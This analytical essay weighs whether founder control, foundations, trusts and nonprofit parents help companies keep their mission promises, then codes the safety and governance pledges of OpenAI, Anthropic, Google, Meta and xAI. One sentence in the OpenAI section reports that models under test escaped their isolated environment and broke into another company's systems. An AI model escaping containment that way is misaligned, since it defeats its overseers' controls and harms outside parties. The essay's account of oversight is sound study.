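Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13% of Meta's shares and roughly 60% of its votes. Page and Brin have a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outside shareholders can do very little against such majorities. In 2019 about two-thirds of Facebook's outside votes supported appointing an independent chairman, but the proposal failed because Zuckerberg opposed it. Facebook had also planned to issue shares without votes, so that he could give away most of his fortune without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial.

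Facebook and Google, whose founders kept voting control, account for four of the eight broken promises on the list of 14: their own and those of Oculus and WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought. No investor could have forced Zuckerberg to break Facebook's three. The WhatsApp and Oculus promises had a further weakness, because they came from founders who had sold their companies to Zuckerberg, and he had never shared their dislike of advertising or compulsory accounts. Four cases cannot establish a rate, especially when they come from two famous companies that journalists watch closely, but they do show that founder control is not enough to protect a promise.

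Google's founders used their voting control both for and against its mission in China. In 2006 Google launched a Chinese search engine that censored its results. In January 2010 it announced that it would stop censoring them, and within months it moved the service to Hong Kong, giving up much of a huge market. A company whose founders lacked voting control might have found that harder. By 2018 Google was developing another censored search engine for China, which it abandoned after its employees protested. Brin and Page had enough votes to stop any of these decisions.

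Craigslist, where Newmark and Buckmaster outvoted eBay, is the better example in favor of founder control, but they could have used the same votes to fill the site with advertisements. Voting control reliably protects only the founder's freedom to decide. How the company earns its money and what the founder has already given up for the mission are therefore better predictors of whether a company will keep its mission than the size of the founder's majority.

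That freedom also shrinks as the founders sell their shares. At both companies, a share with ten votes generally becomes an ordinary share with one vote when its holder sells it, so the founders give up control at a pace they choose. Page and Brin kept their shares when they left their executive jobs in December 2019.

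## Which structural features went with persistence

Some of a company's arrangements should change a forecaster's estimate, while others only seem relevant. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how common a feature is among kept promises divided by how common it is among broken ones. The forecaster multiplies the odds of a kept promise by this ratio, as in the example of the sincere founders. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the feature is useless for forecasting, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

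### Calculating a ratio and its error

Dmitrenko's catalogue is the best available source for this, because it includes projects whether or not anything went wrong. Of its 105 open-source projects, 25 became less open and 80 did not. Foundations held 41 of the 80 and 2 of the 25, so the ratio for being in a foundation is

(41 ÷ 80) ÷ (2 ÷ 25) = 6.4.

The table adds a second feature from the same catalogue and repeats the foundation feature for the list of 14 promises, using the strict coder's outcomes.

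| Feature | Among kept | Among broken | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a foundation (105 projects) | 41 of 80 | 2 of 25 | 6.4 | 1.7 to 25 |
| No venture-backed company in charge (105 projects) | 51 of 80 | 1 of 25 | 15.9 | 2.3 to 109 |
| In a foundation (14 promises) | 4 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 5.3 | 0.8 to 36 |

The interval comes from the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, which for the first row is

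√(1/41 − 1/80 + 1/2 − 1/25) = 0.687.

The ends of the 95% confidence interval come from dividing and multiplying 6.4 by e^(1.96 × 0.687), or about 3.8. Nearly all of the standard error comes from the term 1/2, which represents the two foundation projects that became less open, so adding hundreds of projects that stayed open would hardly narrow the interval.

If the base rate for keeping a promise is 50%, a ratio of 6.4 raises the chance to 86%, with an interval of 63% to 96%. This relies on the large assumption that a ratio from open-source software applies to other kinds of promise.

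Press coverage inflates the share of broken promises, which biases base rates but not likelihood ratios, because a ratio compares how common a feature is among kept promises with how common it is among broken ones. But the ratio is biased if the search for cases favours the feature itself. Most of the kept promises on the list of 14 were found by searching among foundations, so the ratio in the third row is probably too high as well as very uncertain.

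Multiplying several ratios together can be misleading when the features overlap. Of the 43 foundation projects, 40 also had no venture-backed company in charge, so the first two rows mostly describe the same projects. Applying both ratios to the starting odds of 80 to 25 gives 326 to 1 odds of persistence. One of those 40 projects failed, so their actual odds were 39 to 1, and the multiplication understates the risk of failure about eightfold.

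Only 15 projects can help separate the effect of being in a foundation from the effect of being led by a venture-backed company. Three were in a foundation but led by a venture-backed company, and one of them became less open. The other twelve had neither feature, and none became less open. This may mean that venture money matters more than the foundation, but one event in 15 projects is very weak evidence.

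### Founders who would have kept the promise anyway

A founder who gives an outsider power over her company probably cares more about the mission than one who doesn't. If she would have kept her promise anyway, the structure will appear to have caused what was due to her character, a problem statisticians call confounding.

A useless structure can look quite good for this reason. Suppose that 50 of 100 founders are committed and keep their promises 80% of the time, while the other 50 are casual and keep theirs 40% of the time. Thirty of the committed founders and ten of the casual ones give an outsider a veto, which has no effect at all. The founders with a veto keep 28 of their 40 promises and the others keep 32 of 60. The likelihood ratio for the veto is then

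(28 ÷ 60) ÷ (12 ÷ 40) = 1.6.

A forecaster can still use the 1.6 figure, because a veto is evidence about the founder. The figure stops being useful when founders adopt vetoes for other reasons, such as a regulator requiring them or recruits asking about them. It would also be bad advice to tell a founder who is casual about the mission that a veto will make her keep it.

Matched comparisons reduce this problem. The same managers at Confluent restricted their own tools and left Kafka open, so their character can't explain the difference, but differences between the products might. Confluent restricted the tools it expected to sell, and a free Kafka brings it customers, so it might have left Kafka open even without the foundation.

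Thomsen and Levorsen's 95 Danish pairs have the opposite strengths. Chance, size and industry can't easily explain the gap in survival, but the founders were different people, and the ones who chose foundations may already have run steadier companies. In the larger Danish study, Thomsen and colleagues wrote that finding the cause would take an instrumental method, which relies on something that pushed some founders towards a foundation for reasons unrelated to their company's prospects. The Danish tax relief that ended in 1987 might work, if someone compared companies whose founders retired shortly before and after the change.

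The best evidence against confounding comes from owners who tried to break a promise and couldn't. Synadia wanted to take NATS back, the Internet Society wanted to sell the .org registry, and the Hershey trustees wanted to sell the chocolate company. The owners' good intentions can't explain why the old arrangement survived in these three cases. But the cases are a poor sample, because blocked attempts make news and owners who expect a veto to hold may never try.

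### Ranking the seven features

A feature counts as strong here if it is associated with a large difference in outcomes or has stopped an owner who wanted to break the promise, and if no other explanation seems likely to account for all of that evidence. It is suggestive if the evidence links it to persistence but another explanation could account for the link, and unsupported if the evidence is missing or mixed.

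| Feature | Rank | Main evidence | What could explain it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing to gain must agree to any change | Strong | The .org registry, NATS | Owners who expect to break a promise don't grant a veto |
| The company needs little outside capital | Strong | 1 of 52 projects with no venture-backed company in charge became less open, against 24 of 53 with one | Investors choose projects that are worth restricting |
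| Outsiders can sue or intervene | Suggestive | Hershey | Failed or missing interventions get less attention |
| The people in control gain nothing from a sale | Suggestive | Danish foundations | Steady companies choose foundations |
| Revenue does not depend on breaking the promise | Suggestive | Kafka, Wikipedia | Coders judge this after they know the outcome |
| The wording is specific | Unsupported | No comparison group | |
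| Users or staff can easily leave | Unsupported | Mixed results after software forks | |

Founder control and public benefit status both leave the power to amend a company's founding mission with people who may want to change it. The useful arrangement requires the consent of someone who would not profit from the change.

**Who can enforce the mission.** A right to sue works only if somebody uses it, while a veto works even if its holder does nothing. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court over Hershey. Massachusetts had a similar power over the sale of edX, but the sale closed. A 2024 article in ProMarket argued that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, and that an AI company can make its mission credible only by giving outsiders powers they can act on. According to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, Elon Musk's suit over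 OpenAI's mission failed in 2026 because he brought it too late, and the court never ruled on whether the mission binds the company.

The enforcer's interests matter too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the company and its larger stockholders can sue the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, while they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something profitable but dangerous. Successful enforcement can also leave the intended beneficiaries worse off. Fortune (2016) reported that fourteen years after the court stopped the Hershey sale, the company still made up more than two-thirds of the school trust's investments. The Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff said that money meant for needy children was "being exposed to needless risk".

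**Who gains from a sale.** Many building societies adopted a rule that sends members' conversion windfalls to charity, but it removed the gain only for some members. According to Newbury Building Society's *Charitable Assignment*, members who have joined since 21 February 2000 are asked to sign over to charity any windfall from a conversion in their first five years. Many members could now profit from a conversion, because they joined before that date or have passed the five-year mark. Newbury's survival as a mutual is weak evidence for the rule, since Newbury adopted it in the last year of the conversion wave and small societies had rarely been candidates for conversion.

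Removing personal gain is not enough by itself to preserve a mission, since the board members who agreed to sell .org and edX could not have kept the money.

**Promises seem to have lasted where revenue did not depend on breaking them.** LinkedIn had no need to charge for Kafka, and Wikipedia lives on donations, while WhatsApp's buyer sold advertising. The pattern is persuasive, but it is easy to find in hindsight, because someone can almost always argue that a broken promise was expensive to keep. In a fair test, one coder would estimate, from documents written before the pressure event, how much the company would earn by breaking the promise, and another would record whether the company kept it.

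This feature also affects how to interpret the Danish record. If Fried and Reiter are right that the Hershey trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation depend on profit, the companies they control lasted partly because mission and profit were aligned. Those companies then provide little evidence about missions that require giving up profit.

Specifically worded promises ought to last longer because a breach is easier to prove. The list of 14 can't test this because it excluded vague promises, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 by construction.

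The clearer benefit of precision is that outsiders can tell whether a company kept its commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined pledges that 16 companies had signed. Some were vague, such as those to "protect children", and only the one on public reporting gave the public any way to check what a company had done. The paper recommended that each commitment state what would count as evidence of completion. Precise wording could make a company's record look worse than a vaguer rival's, because coders can find its breaches. Vital Farms, a public benefit corporation, lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its benefits, according to Variant, and a coder would be unlikely to mark that as broken.

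Loose statements may still matter in court. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, judges in California and Delaware can consider outside evidence, such as a company's public statements, when deciding whether the company has followed its articles of incorporation.

**The need for outside capital** went with less persistence. The venture-backed projects are the main evidence, and other industries point the same way. Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK* reports that a British parliamentary group concluded in 2004 that building societies had converted mainly to raise new capital, not because of regulation. The windfalls are a good rival explanation, since members and executives had reasons to convert even at a society with plenty of capital. OpenAI's leaders also cited the need for capital when they created a for-profit arm in 2019, having judged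 that donations could not pay for the most advanced models.

Whose money a company uses seems to matter more than how much it spends. Thomsen and colleagues expected foundation ownership to suit industries with long time horizons, including those that need a lot of research or equipment, as long as the company can fund much of its own growth.

**How easily users or staff can leave.** The threat of a fork did not stop Redis, Elastic or HashiCorp from restricting their software licences, though actual forks may have helped bring back an open licence at Redis and Elastic. Staff can push a company toward its mission or away from it. Google's employees protested against a censored search engine for China. OpenAI's employees forced the return of a chief executive dismissed by the board responsible for the company's mission.

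### Can any structure hold when a company needs billions?

Sceptics see little use in ranking these features for AI companies. They argue that staying among the leaders takes enormous sums for computing power and staff, which only large technology companies and investors can supply. Those backers have to justify the spending, so they will avoid a company that might refuse to release a profitable model. A company that takes its mission seriously will therefore lose its funding and researchers and fall behind. On this view, only companies that behave like any other business will remain at the frontier, regardless of their charters.

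The argument also explains why unusual structures exist at all. On this view, a trust or a nonprofit parent survives only until it costs somebody important a lot of money. Then the managers either change the structure or reinterpret the mission, arguing that a company has to be a leader to make the technology safe. If neither works, the staff and the computing power can move to another company, leaving the guardians in charge of an organization with little left in it. The years in which a structure goes unchallenged are therefore no evidence that it works.

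Fried and Reiter also argue that if one company gives up a dangerous but profitable project, a competitor without guardians will take it on, so keeping the promise may achieve little. This is a bigger problem for a promise about AI's effects on humanity, which depend on the whole industry, than for WhatsApp's promise to have no advertisements, which benefited its users whatever other messaging services did.

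The first reply is that investors have funded companies with such limits. Microsoft and other backers of OpenAI agreed to a cap on their profits. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, although a trust could choose most of its board. A company that investors compete to fund can set terms that a weaker one could not. A sceptic can answer that investors accepted these terms because they expected them never to matter, and that Anthropic's investors had some protection, since a large enough majority of shareholders can dismiss the trustees.

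A second reply points to companies that shareholders don't control. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) credits a shared sense of purpose for the fact that nonprofit-controlled businesses survive and even thrive in industries from beer brewing to artificial intelligence, which standard theories of the company fail to explain. *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) objects that such accounts often oversimplify. It separates companies that a nonprofit owns for the income from those it controls to advance a social aim. The success of the first kind doesn't show that the second can resist its investors. The full article, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026), argues that the law should focus on keeping a nonprofit's board independent of investors in the business, more than of its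 founders or donors.

The blocked sales are better evidence against the claim that owners can always evade a formal structure. However, neither the Internet Society nor the Hershey trust needed the money to keep its service running. The sceptics have in mind companies that must raise billions from investors every year or two, and none of the cases in which a structure clearly stopped an owner involved such a company.

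OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the closest thing to a test. The company tried to reduce its nonprofit's power, and Fried and Reiter attribute its difficulty in doing so to regulation by Delaware and California, whose attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control. This preserved the right to overrule investors, which the new guardians had not yet used. The restructuring did remove the cap on investors' profits, which would have cost them money.

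## OpenAI's record against its own commitments

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, opened a for-profit arm in March 2019 and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. During that time it made several promises specific enough to check. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

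| Promise | Made | Strict coder | Lenient coder | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research free of any need for a financial return | Dec 2015 | Abandoned, Mar 2019 | Diluted | 3.2 |
| Stop competing with a safer project that nears AGI first, and assist it | Apr 2018 | Kept, untested | Kept, untested | 8.7 |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Mar 2019 | Abandoned, Oct 2025 | Diluted | 6.6 |
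| The nonprofit controls the business | Mar 2019 | Diluted, Oct 2025 | Kept | 6.6 |
| The nonprofit governs any AGI | May 2023 | Abandoned, Oct 2025 | Diluted | 2.4 |
| A fifth of computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI | Jul 2023 | Abandoned, May 2024 | Diluted | 0.9 |

OpenAI broke five of the six promises according to the strict coder and four according to the lenient one. The promises were in force for a total of 28.4 years, so the strict coder's count gives a rate of 18% a year, three times the rate on the list of 14. But three of the five ended in a single transaction, and counting them as one promise leaves three breaks in 19.4 years, or 15% a year. That may still be too high, because broken promises are easier to remember than kept ones and nobody has coded everything OpenAI has published.

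### The founding promise, the Charter and the computing pledge

OpenAI's founding announcement described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it offered the first investors in its for-profit arm up to 100 times their money. The strict coder counts that as the first contrary act. The lenient coder points out that returns were capped and that OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation.

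OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 pledges that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition, so the pledge is untested, but it may be tested soon. Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring. If a rival is at a similar stage, whether the pledge applies depends on whether OpenAI itself judges that rival to be value-aligned.

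In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts with the Charter's focus on AGI. The principles commit OpenAI to working with governments and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further" (Euronews, 2026). This promise to cooperate is weaker than a promise to stop competing. A coder would record a dilution if the principles had replaced the Charter, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September.

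The computing pledge was the most precise of the six and lasted the shortest time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Outsiders cannot check how much computing power those groups get for the work, so the lenient coder has to take the company's word.

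### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

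OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

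A coder should record Altman's dismissal and reinstatement as a pressure event, not a broken promise. The nonprofit's legal power did not change, and the board used it for both decisions. If WilmerHale was right, the dispute was not a conflict between the mission and profit, which makes it weaker evidence for Fried and Reiter's view that guardians overreached. It is still strong evidence that staff have leverage over guardians.

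### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors. The money would turn into debt unless the company restructured to let investors own shares with no cap on profits, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). On 27 December OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The company argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

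Former employees, charities and Musk objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already investigating. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said that talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general had led to the decision. It still planned to remove the profit caps. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the three arrangements.

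| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors; can halt the release of a model |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
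| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The percentages in the first two columns come from press reports. A warrant is a right to receive more shares later, in this case if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

As with the .org registry, outsiders with legal power intervened, but here they only partly succeeded, because the restructuring ended the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The strict coder rates control as "diluted" because the nonprofit used to manage the whole business and can now veto only one kind of decision. The lenient coder rates it as "kept" because the nonprofit still chooses everyone who runs the company.

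OpenAI's own account supports the lenient coder. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that the deal gave it access to major resources before AGI arrives. He called the result the industry's strongest mission-focused governance. It is stronger than an ordinary PBC's because OpenAI can change its mission only with the nonprofit's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general.

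### Equity and control

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company's equity, a stake worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Microsoft holds about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. A separate class of shares, called Class N, gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, regardless of how much equity it holds. Gioino confused equity with control when he wrote that the Foundation "ceded 74% control".

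Equity does matter for keeping directors in place. The Foundation can remove a director by a vote of its own board, but two-thirds of the shareholders can remove one too, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share votes and the Foundation votes its 26% to protect a director, the opponents need

66.7 ÷ 74 = 90%

of all the other shares. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, they would need 66.7 ÷ 80, or 83%.

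Whether the Foundation gained or lost money depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that all the old caps would have been reached once the company had paid out a total of C, and that the nonprofit was due 2% of everything up to C and all of everything beyond it. If the company eventually pays out a larger total, V, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit 0.02C + (V − C). Its present stake gives it 0.26V. The two are equal when

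V − 0.98C = 0.26V, so V = 0.98C ÷ 0.74 = 1.32C.

The Foundation is better off than it was under the profit caps if OpenAI pays out less than about 1.3 times the capped total, and worse off if it pays out more. The warrant raises that threshold. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the threshold. OpenAI had presented the caps as a way to share extraordinary profits from AGI with humanity, but if profits are that large, the Foundation will now receive less than it would have under the caps.

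Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though its directors receive none of the money.

### Mission wording in the tax filings

An American charity must describe its mission in its annual tax return. The description has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether the charity is keeping to its purpose (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024 contain six versions of its mission, so the statement changed five times, not the six in Gioino's headline.

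- The filing for 2018 dropped a sentence about wanting to share plans and capabilities openly.
- The filing for 2021 made building general-purpose AI part of the mission itself.
- The filing for 2022 added the word "safely".
- The filing for 2024 cut the mission to one sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

Most of the press coverage was about the removal of the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thought it signalled that profit now ranked above safety and would make the boards harder to hold to account. Gioino wrote that every earlier filing contained the word, but in her own quotations it appears only in those for 2022 and 2023. The others used the phrase "safe AI".

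OpenAI answered that the new wording serves the same goal. It has a good case, because the new sentence is close to the mission in its 2018 Charter. The PBC's certificate of incorporation also now requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. That clause gives the attorneys general more to enforce than the old wording in the tax return would.

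The other deletion in the same edit matters more for coding whether OpenAI kept its mission. It removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had stayed in the filings for five years after OpenAI took on investors who expected a return. The new text is too broad to code as kept or broken because it no longer rules anything out.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026. Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, but OpenAI never promised to keep ChatGPT ad-free, so neither coder makes an entry, although many users were surely as disappointed as WhatsApp's were.

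When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT, it made new promises that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not sell users' data to them. Google made similar promises when it went public in 2004. Researchers can date OpenAI's new promises and track whether it keeps them, but the one about answers will be hard to check, because a conversation has no ranked list of results in which to look for the small biases that worried Brin and Page.

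### Musk v. Altman

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars. He sued Altman and the company, arguing that they had betrayed the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026. He lost because he had sued too late. The result did not settle whether they had betrayed that purpose, so it should not change any row in the table.

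Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial on 12 May that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's overseers use their power, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the dates, models and reasons are not public. A delay is also a smaller setback for a company than a refusal.

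Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may only have been describing its staff. Critics took the remark as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, reports that a court filing in the case put Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. He can gain or lose from OpenAI's contracts with those companies as well as from OpenAI's own success. The earlier ranking of structural features included whether the people in control gain from a sale. For OpenAI, a forecaster should also consider whether they gain from its dealings with suppliers.

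### Compliance with the 20 terms

In early September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance term by term.

| Critics' verdict | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the Charter stays published |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
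| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; a yearly public report |

Even these critics did not identify a definite breach. But they could confirm compliance with only five terms, and they assumed it for eight others because nothing public suggested otherwise. The agreement requiring the company to supply the nonprofit with staff and the contract giving the safety committee its veto are not public. The attorneys general can ask for both, so they can check much more than a coder relying on public documents can.

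**The second director.** OpenAI met this term days after the assessment and about six weeks before the deadline. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher and former employee, to the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the term, but OpenAI did what it had agreed to do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

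**Staff for oversight.** In September the critics found no evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to supervising the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, while OpenAI has thousands of employees. The term requires only resources that are "reasonably required", so a coder who cannot see the support agreement should leave the entry open.

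The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The critics expected the first around late October 2026, but there was no public sign of it by early December. That is not enough to record a breach, because the attorneys general may have agreed a later date. A coder should mark the report as "not established" and check again.

The OpenAI Foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI then announced that the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation approved that much in eight months but had paid out only part of it, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that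 pace it commits about 0.9% of its assets a year, close to the rate at which the largest Danish industrial foundations give. American private foundations must pay out about 5%, but that rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

**Safety decisions.** In July 2026 OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. In November Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had negotiated the concessions, sued the Foundation and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, ignoring its own policies and obstructing his investigation. He sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a ruling may not settle whether OpenAI broke the 2025 terms.

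OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet weighed the two accounts. The suit does show that a state attorney general is willing to act, which the edX sale gave reason to doubt.

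### Newer safety pledges

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, commits the company to reviewing it at least once a year. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months. A review need not lead to an edit, so the missing update does not prove that OpenAI broke this commitment. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework and take steps to slow its training in the meantime. Critics said the revision should have come before a serious incident rather than after one.

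OpenAI also made a more specific promise, to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control. In September the watchdog group the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's AI safety law penalises companies that do not follow their own published safety frameworks, so a pledge of this kind is harder to break quietly than WhatsApp's blog post was.

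Altman also promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate OpenAI's safety. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The organisations work on site under agreed rules on scope, disputes and publication. The pilot looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The strict coder records the promise as "diluted", while the lenient coder waits to code it because OpenAI calls this a first phase.

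### What a stock market listing could change

Within days of OpenAI's confidential IPO filing in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). According to Not For Private Gain in September, the listing would reportedly happen in 2027 or sooner.

On paper, new shareholders cannot take away the Foundation's powers. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create another class of shares that elects directors, or to amend its charter in a way that disadvantages the Class N shares. The safety committee's veto is less certain because it rests on an unpublished contract. The Foundation's approval may also not be independent, because nine of its 11 directors will be deciding on the listing for both the Foundation and the company.

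## The records of Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI. By then Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known safety promise. The table applies the same coding rules to Anthropic, Google, Meta, and xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023.

| Company | Promise | Made | Strict coder | Lenient coder | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
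| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Sep 2023 | Abandoned | Diluted | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | Define the next danger level's tests before training a model that reaches the current one | Sep 2023 | Abandoned | Diluted | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | No training on users' chats without explicit permission | Jun 2024 | Diluted | Kept | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | No advertising in Claude | Feb 2026 | Kept | Kept | 0.8 |
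| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Feb 2026 | Kept | Kept | 0.8 |
| Google | DeepMind's patient data never linked to Google products | Jul 2016 | Abandoned | Kept | 3.2 |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Jun 2018 | Abandoned | Diluted | 6.7 |
| Meta | Openly available AI models | Jul 2024 | Abandoned | Diluted | 1.7 |
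| xAI | A final safety framework within three months | Feb 2025 | Abandoned | Diluted | 0.2 |

The strict coder finds that companies failed to keep seven of the nine promises, and the lenient coder finds that they failed to keep five. Over 18.1 years of observation, the strict count gives a rate of 39% a year, compared with 18% for OpenAI and 6% for the list of 14. The 39% is not suitable for forecasting, and the table is more useful for seeing how such promises end than for estimating how often they do. Critics and journalists drew attention to most of the broken promises, while the companies' safety policies contain dozens of more routine commitments that nobody has coded. The two promises Anthropic has clearly kept are less than a year old.

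In June 2024, Anthropic said that it did not train its models on what users typed unless they gave explicit permission. In August 2025, it began asking users of its consumer products to accept new terms, with the switch that allowed training already turned on. Coders disagree most about promises that end this way. The lenient coder sees a choice because anyone could turn the switch off, while the strict coder doubts that a preset switch counts as explicit permission.

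### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Like Patagonia's, the trust is a purpose trust. At first it had the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and it gained more seats as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information, which it may withhold to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

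The trustees and the stockholders can amend the trust's terms together. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also amend them without the trustees, and Morley and colleagues called this power "a kind of failsafe" that protects investors. The required supermajority rises over time, on the reasoning that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

Between 2023 and October 2026, directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the others on the board for a few weeks at most. The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, according to Zinner. Its fourth director, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April. In May one of the trust's other three directors, Jay Kreps of Confluent, resigned, and his seat was still empty on 7 October (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the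 trust, two founders and one director elected by investors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

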